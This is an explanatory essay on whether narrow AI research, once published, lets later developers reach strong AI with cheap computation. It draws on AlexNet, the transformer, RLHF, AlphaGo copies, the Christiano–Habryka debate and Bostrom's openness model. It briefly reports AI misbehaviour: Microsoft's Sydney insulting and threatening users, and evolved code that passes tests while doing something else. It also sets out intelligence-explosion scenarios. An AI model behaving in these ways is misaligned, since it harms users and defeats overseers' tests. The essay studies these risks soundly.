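# Can today's narrow AI research become a stepping stone to strong AI that others build by brute-force computation?

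## What is the stepping-stone argument?

The stepping-stone argument in AI forecasting holds that research on AI systems with a single, modest purpose can bring far more capable systems closer, even when the researchers don't aim to. Other people adopt the methods from this research and use large amounts of cheap computation to make up for what they don't understand. The argument bears on whether a laboratory should publish its methods and models, because it implies that work that looks harmless by itself may carry a risk.

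Narrow AI is a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go or translating text. Strong AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) starts from Shane Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, narrow and strong AI differ in degree. Driving a car takes more generality than chess, and the survey counts AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached the top level in several board games, as part of a trend towards breadth. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, instead requires AGI to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to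 solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created.

Current general-purpose models are hard to classify as either narrow or strong AI. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues could still write that no existing AI achieved goals beyond a rather narrow domain. Now a single model translates, writes software and answers medical questions. Researchers disagree about whether any of these models already counts as strong AI, partly because they define the term differently.

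Nearly all such systems get their abilities from training. The developer starts with a network containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program changes them step by step until the network does well on examples or in practice games. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per weight per token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training a network with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, each used once, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², FLOP. One chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost two years for that. A thousand such chips would need about 17 hours if the work divided perfectly, and the training compute would be the same.

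A project can leave behind an idea, a training recipe, code, and trained weights. Suppose a team builds a program that learns Go by playing against itself. The idea is simply that self-play can replace records of human games. The training recipe is the set of choices that make the idea work, including the shape of the network, the number of games, how fast the weights change, and what to do when training goes wrong. The code carries out the recipe. The trained weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the player without repeating the training. Someone who has only the idea must still find a recipe by trial and error and then pay for the whole training run.

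### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Narrow projects produce methods that work beyond the task for which their makers designed them.
2. These methods reach other developers, through release, through copying, or with staff who change employers.
3. The cost of applying the methods falls.
4. More computation can make up for what developers still do not understand.
5. So a later developer, perhaps a less careful one, can build strong AI sooner than would otherwise have been possible.

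A later developer is anyone who builds a capability after the first developer has demonstrated it, usually with less money or expertise. Such a developer comes later to the methods it borrows, but could still be the first to reach strong AI.

Premise 1 is false if narrow methods stay narrow. Hand-written rules about pawn structure can make a chess program strong, but they don't help anyone build a program that translates French. If most narrow methods were like this, narrow research could go on for decades without bringing anyone closer to strong AI. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* leans towards this view when it sharply distinguishes AGI work from specialised programs for chess, diagnosis or driving. But that distinction concerns research aims, and a method can turn out to be general even if its inventor only wanted a better chess program.

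Methods might also not spread, which would make premise 2 false. Developers might succeed in keeping them secret. Or papers and code could spread without the tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work. Release may also matter little if rivals would have found the same method a few months later anyway, a complication that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in his analysis of openness in AI development.

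Premise 3 is about money. It fails if chips stop getting cheaper and training methods stop getting more efficient. Even if it is true, it can give the conclusion little support, because the price of repeating an old result may drop steeply while strong AI remains affordable only to the richest firms.

Most of the controversy is about premise 4. More computation helps only if a method can use it, as *The Curve of Capability*, an online essay, illustrates with Go. The strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some of them did not improve at all on a faster processor. After the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random continuations, each doubling of computing power raised a program's rating by a roughly constant amount. Computation did replace knowledge of Go, but only after someone found a method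 that could use it.

Everitt and colleagues report a blunter objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess. They answer that an AI might also have better mental representations than people do, and so surpass them in quality as well as speed. This seems right, but it concedes to Walsh that speed alone is not enough, and it leaves open where the better representations would come from. Premise 4 holds only if extra computation during training can produce them.

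The conclusion can fail even if all four premises hold. The first developer, with the most money and staff, may reach strong AI before any borrower does, despite the borrower's head start.

A small formula shows how the parts hang together. Let K be the know-how within a developer's reach, C the computation that the developer's budget buys, and U(C) the least know-how with which that much computation is enough for strong AI. The developer can succeed once

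K ≥ U(C).

Publication raises K, falling prices raise C, and premise 4 is that U shrinks as C grows. Nobody can measure K or U, so the formula predicts nothing. It does show, however, that borrowed methods and cheap computation reinforce each other only if computation replaces some of the understanding a developer needs, but not nearly all of it. If computation replaces so much that U soon drops to almost nothing, developers can build strong AI once chips are cheap, without the narrow research. If it replaces hardly any, everyone has to wait for the theory, and brute force hardly helps.

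### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward most of these steps, though not as a numbered argument, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought that people outside the field paid too much attention to how large a computer AI would require, because hardware is easier to chart than understanding. He proposed thinking instead about the minimum understanding researchers need, and wrote that "the better the computing hardware, the less understanding you need to build an AI."

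His limiting case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding, by retaining the chance mutations that worked. This proves that a process without understanding can produce intelligence, but not how much time and computation it needs. Evolution had a planet and a few billion years, so its success doesn't show whether a developer could do the same with a data centre and a deadline.

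More computing power makes AI easier to build, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should also make it easier to build Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. He could accept success at both or failure at both, but he worried about success at AI combined with failure at Friendliness. Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, makes that combination steadily easier to reach. He also joked that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

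In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) describes AI emerging as working algorithms accumulate, much as species emerged as mutations accumulated. The researchers have no deep understanding of how the combination works, yet they believe it will be friendly. Towards the end, he describes a nightmare scenario in which mature, powerful, publicly available techniques combine to yield an unfriendly AI but can't be used to build a friendly one unless somebody redoes three decades of work. He had in mind neural networks, which are opaque to their users, and evolutionary programming, which produces code that does what its user asked under test conditions but may also do something else.

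Hardware, like methods, can be a stepping stone. In another of his scenarios, an international consortium develops molecular nanotechnology responsibly and guards against all its physical dangers. Extremely powerful computers then spread as a by-product, and someone uses them to build an unfriendly AI by brute force.

He hedged this argument more than the joke suggests. He doubted that a thousandfold increase in hardware would produce anywhere near a thousandfold increase in effective intelligence, but added that such a doubt is unreliable when nobody can do the calculation. Humans have about three times the brain of a chimpanzee and six times the prefrontal cortex. From this he inferred that software matters more than hardware, and that a small gain in hardware can support a large improvement in software. Even if the task became easier, he expected the first success to go to people who made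 a tremendous effort, which fits a well-funded rival much better than a careless amateur with borrowed code.

One reason a later developer might be less careful is that as strong AI becomes easier to build, more groups can build it, and the least careful of fifty groups is probably less careful than the least careful of three. But safety methods can spread by the same routes as other research. Yudkowsky allowed that as long as no single AI can do catastrophic damage to the whole world, researchers can learn from one another's successes at Friendliness, and a majority of safe systems may be enough. He did not expect to be in that situation, because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and after such a jump the first system past some threshold might determine the outcome by itself. Someone who expects gradual progress can therefore accept every premise about methods and computation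 and still be much less alarmed by the conclusion.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter for a Springer volume on the technological singularity, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe several ways hardware could advance AI. Faster machines run existing brute-force solutions faster, and abundant hardware gives researchers a reason to look for such solutions where none exist. Cheap computation also lets researchers run far more experiments in algorithm design. Muehlhauser and Salamon also discuss a computing overhang, in which there is already enough computing power for a far more capable system once someone finds the right method. Researchers learn from experiments, so computation can add to their understanding and not simply substitute for it. In the formula above, C would then raise K as well as lower U.

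Bostrom repeated the central claim in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises the passage as saying that with more hardware at a given point, building machine intelligence is likely to need less understanding and brute-force techniques become more likely.

### Three senses of brute force

Brute force generally means using more computation in place of a better understanding of how intelligence works. Writers use the phrase for at least three procedures, and the premise about computation is much more plausible for some than for others.

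Blind search is the procedure closest to natural selection. The developer specifies a test of success and lets the computer try enormous numbers of candidates, with little or no insight into why one of them works. All the developer's understanding goes into the test, which is hard to design for strong AI. Checking who won a game of Go takes little computation, but without a similarly easy and reliable test of general intelligence, a developer can't use blind search to build strong AI, however many chips are available.

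Scaling a known recipe means taking a method that already works and giving it a larger network, more data and a longer training run. For example, in 2006 Yudkowsky imagined a prototype whose promising results attract another $100 million, which buys a thousand times as much computing power. Scaling can need vastly less computation than blind search because the recipe already contains what earlier researchers learned. The stepping-stone argument applies most directly to scaling, since narrow projects leave recipes behind. But scaling may stop producing improvements before it reaches strong AI, and then the developer needs a new idea.

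The remaining procedure is to run automated researchers in bulk. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can fully automate AI research and development, software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even if hardware stayed constant. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that if software is not enough, AI systems might also have to improve chip technology, and perhaps chip production. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's argument that a research process in which AI tools do more and more of the work could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent with plans of its own.

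Here a later developer uses computation to run automated researchers, which are meant to find the ideas the developer lacks. That removes the weak point of scaling, but the developer must first get a system that can do all of AI research. Such a system is already close to strong AI, and may count as strong AI by some definitions.

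## Have narrow AI projects supplied the parts of general systems?

The companies that build general-purpose chatbots took several of their main methods from projects with much narrower aims, and published papers document most of the borrowing. This supports premise 1, that methods from narrow projects can turn out to be general. But a history of chatbots includes only the narrow projects that contributed to them. Others, some far more famous in their day, left later developers very little to use.

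### Four lines of descent

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its 1.3 million labelled training images came from ImageNet, a collection that a team at Stanford had put together. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, where its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

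The network had 60 million weights, which was a lot to train on ordinary processors. Krizhevsky used graphics chips (GPUs), which were designed for drawing 3D scenes and can do many multiplications at once. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, had already reported that the main operation in a smaller network of this kind ran 125 to 150 times faster on a graphics chip than on a desktop processor. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, says that Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent a year adjusting and retraining it.

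Later developers reused AlexNet's approach of training large neural networks on graphics chips, along with its evidence that such networks beat hand-designed methods when they have enough data. Chatbots aren't built from AlexNet's weights, which are useful only for images. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

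The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, came from machine translation. The best translation networks of the time were mostly recurrent. They processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before, which left much of a graphics chip's capacity unused. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and let the network compare all the words of a sentence directly.

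For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token to get a score for each pair. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on the average of the values, weighted accordingly. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the whole step is

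Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from becoming so large that learning stalls. In a recurrent network, the number of steps that must happen one after another grows with the length of the sentence, and here it stays constant. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

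The larger of the two translation models took 3.5 days to train on eight graphics chips. On English-to-German translation, it beat the best earlier systems by more than two points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Vaswani and colleagues built the design for translation, but it also did well when they tried it on grammatical parsing.

"Attention Is All You Need," published by Google researchers in 2017, introduced a translation network called the Transformer. One half of the network reads the source sentence, and the other half writes the translation, predicting each word from the source and the words already written. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, was essentially the writing half on its own, trained to continue ordinary text. GPT-3, released in 2020, kept the basic design but was much larger. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 10,000 times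 as much as the larger of the paper's two translation models. This is probably the best example of the stepping-stone argument in the history of AI, because Google published a design for one task and another company got a general system by applying far more computation to it.

Chatbots also depend on a method for learning from human preferences, which researchers first made practical at scale on Atari games and simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the developer normally has to write down what earns reward. This is easy for a game with a score and hard for something like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. A second network learned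 to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If clip 1 leads by one point, the predicted probability that a person will choose it is about 73%. The predictions improved as people made more choices, while the system practised to earn more of the predicted reward. People had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

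Developers of chatbots kept this procedure, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and replaced the clips with written answers. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work at OpenAI, tried a version on language models that year. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that the prototype used an older recurrent design and did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, after adopting the transformer. The preference method probably depended on better language models, in which case a part from one narrow project became useful only once a part from another was available.

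RLHF is a weaker example of an accidental stepping stone than the transformer, though, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a general way to communicate complex goals to AI systems. They used games and robots only as test cases, and the method spread much as they had hoped.

The fourth line, from game-playing systems to reasoning models, is the least certain. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go entirely by playing against itself. A tree search guided by a neural network chose the moves, and the network then learned to predict both the search's choices and the winner of the game, which improved the next round of search. Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. People often describe reasoning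 models as descendants of AlphaGo because both systems make many attempts and an automatic check rewards the successful ones.

The best-documented case is R1, a reasoning model whose training the Chinese company DeepSeek described in some detail in January 2025. R1 descends from narrow AI projects, but mainly from ones other than AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Its learning algorithm is a modified form of proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. DeepSeek's researchers also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. A text has far more possible continuations than a Go position has moves, and the researchers could not train a model to evaluate half-finished answers well enough. R1 also did not learn by self-play, since it had no opponent in training.

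Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) builds directly on the Go programs, since it combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. But it is another narrow system, because it proves theorems in a formal language. OpenAI disclosed too little about o1, the first prominent reasoning model, for outsiders to tell which earlier research it drew on. Some ideas from narrow projects may have reached o1 through the researchers who worked on it rather than through published papers. Noam Brown, who had helped build poker programs that beat top professionals, joined OpenAI in 2023 saying he wanted to make methods from games general, and he worked on o1.

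### Projects that left little behind

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them using some 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file, which its designers had chosen and tuned with the help of grandmasters. This knowledge doesn't apply outside chess, and the chips could do nothing else. The search method was more general, but it was decades older than Deep Blue and needs exact rules and a short list of legal moves.

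Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, an early expert system from Stanford, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Its makers later removed the medical rules and kept the program that applied them, known as a shell, which colleagues used to build a system for lung disease. The shell was reusable, but it was the easier part to build. For every new field, someone still had to interview specialists and write new rules.

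Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined more than a hundred techniques for interpreting clues, proposing answers and scoring the evidence for them. IBM then promoted it for medicine, with disappointing results. A cancer centre in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it. Watson failed to generalise even though it had learned from thousands of old quiz questions, because it had mostly learned how much weight to give components that engineers had designed with the quiz in mind.

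The best-known account of the difference is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that can use much more computation, which has meanwhile become much cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The methods that scale in this way, according to Sutton, are search and learning.

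If he is right, it is fairly clear that a narrow project leaves a stepping stone only if it keeps its knowledge of the task in the data rather than in the program. The attention formula contains nothing specific to German, so a developer can replace the sentence pairs with other text and get a model of something else. Removing the chess from Deep Blue would leave an old search algorithm and chips with no use. Sutton correctly describes Deep Blue as a victory of massive search over human understanding of chess, but it also shows that a program can win by brute force and still be of little use elsewhere.

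Critics have pointed out that the winning methods also contain plenty of human insight. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had designed convolution, AlexNet's central operation, so that a network would recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton concedes that modern vision systems build in convolution and certain invariances. His lesson seems to hold for detailed knowledge about a domain and much less for broad assumptions about how data are structured, and he offers no rule for telling the two apart in advance. Researchers in 2016 could not have used it to predict that attention would do better than recurrence, since both are general learning methods.

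In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) objects to the scope of the lesson. He accepts that scale has kept winning but asks for which problems this is true, and what researchers should do where current methods run into diminishing returns. The first question is fair because the lesson's four examples have a lot in common. Chess and Go have undisputed winners, and people can supply millions of correct answers for speech and images. If a problem has neither, a learning method has much less to learn from, however much computation it uses.

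### General capability without a general method

So far, premise 1 has been about methods that turn out to be general. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described another way narrow systems could lead to strong AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictures AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. AI research itself consists of tasks, and as AI systems take over more of them, new services arrive faster. Eventually the collection can include a service that develops new services. The collection can then handle more or less any task, because it can build whatever service it lacks. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

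General intelligence would then belong to the collection as a whole. Drexler thought this was more realistic and safer than a single self-improving agent, but he also expected such services to help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

On Drexler's view, a narrow system could be a stepping stone to strong AI without containing a reusable idea. Suppose a company builds a program that only makes training software run faster. Its methods may be useless for anything else, but every later AI project can use the program. Even a system as specialised as Deep Blue could contribute to strong AI if its speciality were a part of AI research.

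One weakness of Drexler's account is that something has to decide which services are missing, order them and fit them together. If people do this, the collection is only as fast as they are, and if an AI system does it well across all fields, that system already looks a lot like strong AI. Development since 2019 has also departed somewhat from his account, which suggested more specialised products. Companies now often sell one general model for translation, programming and many other tasks. But Drexler did allow for broad services as well as narrow ones, and these general models now do some AI research work.

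### Would someone else have done it anyway?

Even a project that supplied an essential part may have changed little by publishing it, if other groups were about to publish the same thing. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. With Elinor Barber he examined 264 such cases. He thought many discoveries credited to one person also fit this pattern, because rivals abandon their work once someone else publishes the result. The published literature would then understate how close the competition was. But Merton's co-discoverers were often years apart, so even an inevitable discovery might have come ten years later without its first discoverer.

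AlexNet had a close competitor in DanNet, another convolutional network trained on graphics chips. A group at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four image recognition contests with DanNet in 2011, though Hsu notes that these results were on smaller sets of images and did not change the field. By 2011, ImageNet had been available for two years, and Nvidia's software for general programming of graphics chips for four. Without AlexNet, someone else would very likely have combined these parts by about 2014.

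The transformer also had rivals in ByteNet and ConvS2S, translation networks that used convolution to process whole sentences in parallel. In the comparison by Vaswani and colleagues, ConvS2S scored 25.2 BLEU points on English-to-German translation, while the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the training compute. Without the transformer, developers would still have had an architecture to scale up, but a worse one, and no one knows how much worse it would have been at the size of GPT-3.

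The basic idea of learning from preferences had been in print since at least 2012. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the same approach as earlier researchers, who had tried it on much simpler problems. One could conclude that someone else would soon have applied it to large networks, although apparently nobody had in the previous five years.

Christiano has defended the first of these readings against critics who thought his safety research had sped up dangerous AI. In a January 2023 post, he argues that RLHF was still not very important to the AI business, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought it would become more certain that others would have developed it by then. In a later footnote, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI progress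 by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum on which the post appeared, disagreed strongly. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He put ChatGPT's effect at the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He asked why, if RLHF was bound to happen, no other laboratory except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had set it up in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

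Christiano answered that OpenAI's models had improved in other ways in the meantime. He thought ChatGPT caused such a stir because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, which they would have done by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He added that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was unimpressed by this example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was a commercial bottleneck. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out, but one of the project's leaders was Geoffrey Irving, who had previously run the RLHF work on language models at OpenAI.

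A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Replies to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* cite it as a test of what happens without RLHF. It is weak evidence about RLHF, because the replies rely on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it, and Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

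Christiano and Habryka ended up with fairly similar estimates. Christiano estimated that strong AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka, the critic, put the delay closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share a month or two. These numbers come from multiplying guesses, including one that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, but they give a sense of scale.

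Another commenter replied that if others would have done RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work did no good either. That does not quite follow. Christiano answered that most science and engineering matters mainly by making things happen sooner. But an author who discounts a publication's harm because others would soon have done the same work must discount its benefits too, and it is tempting to discount only one.

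Such estimates also cannot be added up to show that narrow research as a whole made little difference. One reply to Christiano observes that if two founders could not have started a company without each other, each is responsible for all of it by the counterfactual test. Hsu describes neural networks, ImageNet and graphics chips in much the same way, as each needing the others. Any one paper is replaceable because other researchers are working on the same problem. A laboratory that withholds its translation model may delay strong AI by only a few weeks, because its rivals will publish theirs. If all the rivals stopped as well, the delay might be many years.

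## What does a later developer gain from papers, code and trained models?

A later developer saves the most work by getting a rival's trained weights, and the least by learning only that the rival's system works. Published ideas, full recipes, code and the system's outputs fall in between. A developer who hopes to be first to strong AI may also need things that don't exist anywhere yet.

### Knowing that it can be done

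In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI disclosed little about the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but it published charts showing that the model's scores in competition mathematics rose steadily with more computation, both in reinforcement learning and in answering each question. Rivals now knew that this kind of training worked and that more computation would probably improve the results.

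News of a rival's success can change a company's decision even if it contains no technical help. Suppose an attempt costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. A company that gives the attempt a 10% chance expects to get $5 million back, so it shouldn't try. If a rival's demonstration raises its estimate to 60%, the expected return is $30 million. The company still has to find the method, but it can now keep going after a few failures because it knows a working method exists.

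The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California tested how far people could get with this kind of knowledge and a library. In its Nth Country Experiment, from 1964 to 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no secret documents tried to design an atomic bomb. The laboratory judged their design credible, but they did not have to obtain plutonium or build anything. An AI developer with a good design on paper similarly still needs the chips.

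### Published ideas

How much a published idea helps depends on how many others are missing. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, illustrates this with a small model in a footnote. Suppose that a certain AI requires k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. The chance that a lone researcher has all k ideas within y years is

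(1 − e^(−ry))^k,

and for a group of n researchers who work together it is

(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

Suppose r is 0.05, so one person needs 20 years on average to find a given idea. In five years, a lone researcher has a 22.1% chance of finding it, and a group of 20 has a 99.3% chance. If three ideas are missing, the chance of finding all three is the cube of each figure, or about 1.1% for the lone researcher and 98% for the group.

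| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds within 5 years | Group of 20 succeeds within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 99.3% |

If someone publishes two of the three ideas, the lone researcher's chance of success goes up twentyfold, while the group's barely changes. The group goes from being about 90 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher to only four and a half times as likely.

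The effect is larger if there are many individuals. If 20 researchers never talk to one another and three ideas are missing, the chance that at least one researcher finds all three in five years is only about 20%, because each has to make every discovery alone. If one idea is missing, the chance is 99.3%, the same as for the group, and nobody can tell in advance which of the 20 will succeed. The stepping-stone argument warns about this situation, where publication has barely changed when the AI arrives but has greatly changed who might build it.

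Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It assumes that researchers need no computers. If the last step also takes a billion dollars' worth of chips, the lone researcher's 22% drops to zero. The model also treats the ideas as equally hard and independent, although one idea often leads to the next. Its group wastes no time on meetings or duplicated work, which makes the group look more productive than a real one would be. It also assumes that everyone can use a published idea immediately, whereas a real reader has to find it among thousands of papers and get it to work. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom notes that copying takes time and effort, so an inventor may be the only one using an idea for a while even after publishing everything.

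Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it makes the race to advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to install after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could install it and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful competitor overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the same problem. Bostrom thought this effect mattered more than whether openness sped up AI research, which he expected it to do only modestly.

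Closer competition could help by making it less likely that one small group ends up with all the power. Bostrom also points out that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners. But his argument that openness tightens the race seems sound only as long as many developers can afford the computation. In 2016 he could describe computing power as fairly widely distributed. Frontier training runs have since become so expensive that most developers would be far behind even with equal access to ideas.

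### Recipes, code and tacit knowledge

A full recipe removes much of the trial and error. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the size and shape of the network, the mixture of training texts and the main training settings, but OpenAI did not release the code or weights. Meta's researchers followed the recipe closely, trained a model of the same size on 992 graphics chips for about two months, and released it as OPT-175B in May 2022. According to the logbook they also published, they restarted training manually at least 35 times, machines failed, and the model sometimes suddenly got worse, so someone had to decide how far to lower the learning rate.

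In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins described a classic case of such tacit knowledge among laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None of them got one to work from written sources alone, even though the inventors had published the design and the copiers were competent physicists. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

Code is a partial remedy because a program has to specify every choice. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why proximal policy optimisation, the learning algorithm from which DeepSeek later developed its own, outperformed its predecessor. Most of the advantage came from small choices in the code, such as how to rescale the rewards, which the paper introducing the algorithm had either left out or treated as minor details. A reader who implemented only that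 paper's central idea would have missed most of the benefit.

Even with the code, a later developer needs data, chips and people who can tell when a training run is going wrong. Data can be the hardest of these to replace. AlexNet, for example, needed the labelled pictures in ImageNet. Companies that publish their training code often don't publish the data.

Tacit knowledge eventually gets written down. Meta's logbook recorded some of it, and free software libraries now solve many problems that used to need an experienced engineer. Nobody has yet done this for the most recent methods, so tacit knowledge probably makes a new result hard to reproduce for a year or two, but it hardly protects older ones.

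### AlphaGo Zero and its copies

DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go purely by self-play, on 19 October 2017. The larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. One outside estimate of the cost was about $35 million at cloud prices, but it relied on guesses about how many chips DeepMind used. DeepMind described the method in detail in the paper but did not release the code or the weights.

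Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, put the first version of a copy called Leela Zero online within a week. Computation was evidently a bigger obstacle than programming, since he estimated that recomputing DeepMind's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. He asked for volunteers, who ran the program on their own graphics cards and sent in the games. The paper omitted some details, such as the value of the constant that controls how readily the search explores untried moves, so the copiers had to choose a value themselves. In April 2018, Leela Zero came third in an international tournament for Go programs.

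In May 2018, Facebook released the code and weights for ELF OpenGo, its own copy of AlphaZero, after training it on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks. Leela Zero's volunteers, who had started from a paper, then added games played by this stronger model to their training data.

The Go program KataGo, which David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street described in February 2019, shows what a later developer can add. It overtook ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days of training on at most 28 graphics chips. Wu put the total at about 1.4 chip-years, against roughly 74 for ELF OpenGo. At the cloud price of the time, about $2.50 per chip-hour, KataGo's training would have cost about $30,000.

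All three projects relied mainly on the published recipe. Leela Zero replaced DeepMind's budget with donated computation, which is close to what the stepping-stone argument describes. Wu achieved KataGo's 50-fold saving with better training methods, some of them specific to Go; chip prices had not fallen that far in nine months. KataGo is therefore poor evidence for brute force, because Wu understood the problem better than the people who had published the recipe. It does show that a later developer with a modest budget can improve a borrowed method very quickly when the result is easy to check.

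### Learning from a model's answers

A developer can also learn from a system whose method and weights are secret, if the developer can ask it questions. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

The developer first collects questions, for instance programming problems, and has the teacher answer them. It then discards bad answers, such as programs that fail a test. The remaining pairs of questions and answers are the training data. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. If P is the probability it gives to the token the teacher actually wrote, the training program changes the student's weights to reduce

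−log P,

added up over the whole answer. Raising P from 10% to 50% reduces this number from 2.3 to 0.7. After many answers, the student tends to continue a text as the teacher would. The developer then tests the student, finds its weak spots, and collects more questions about those.

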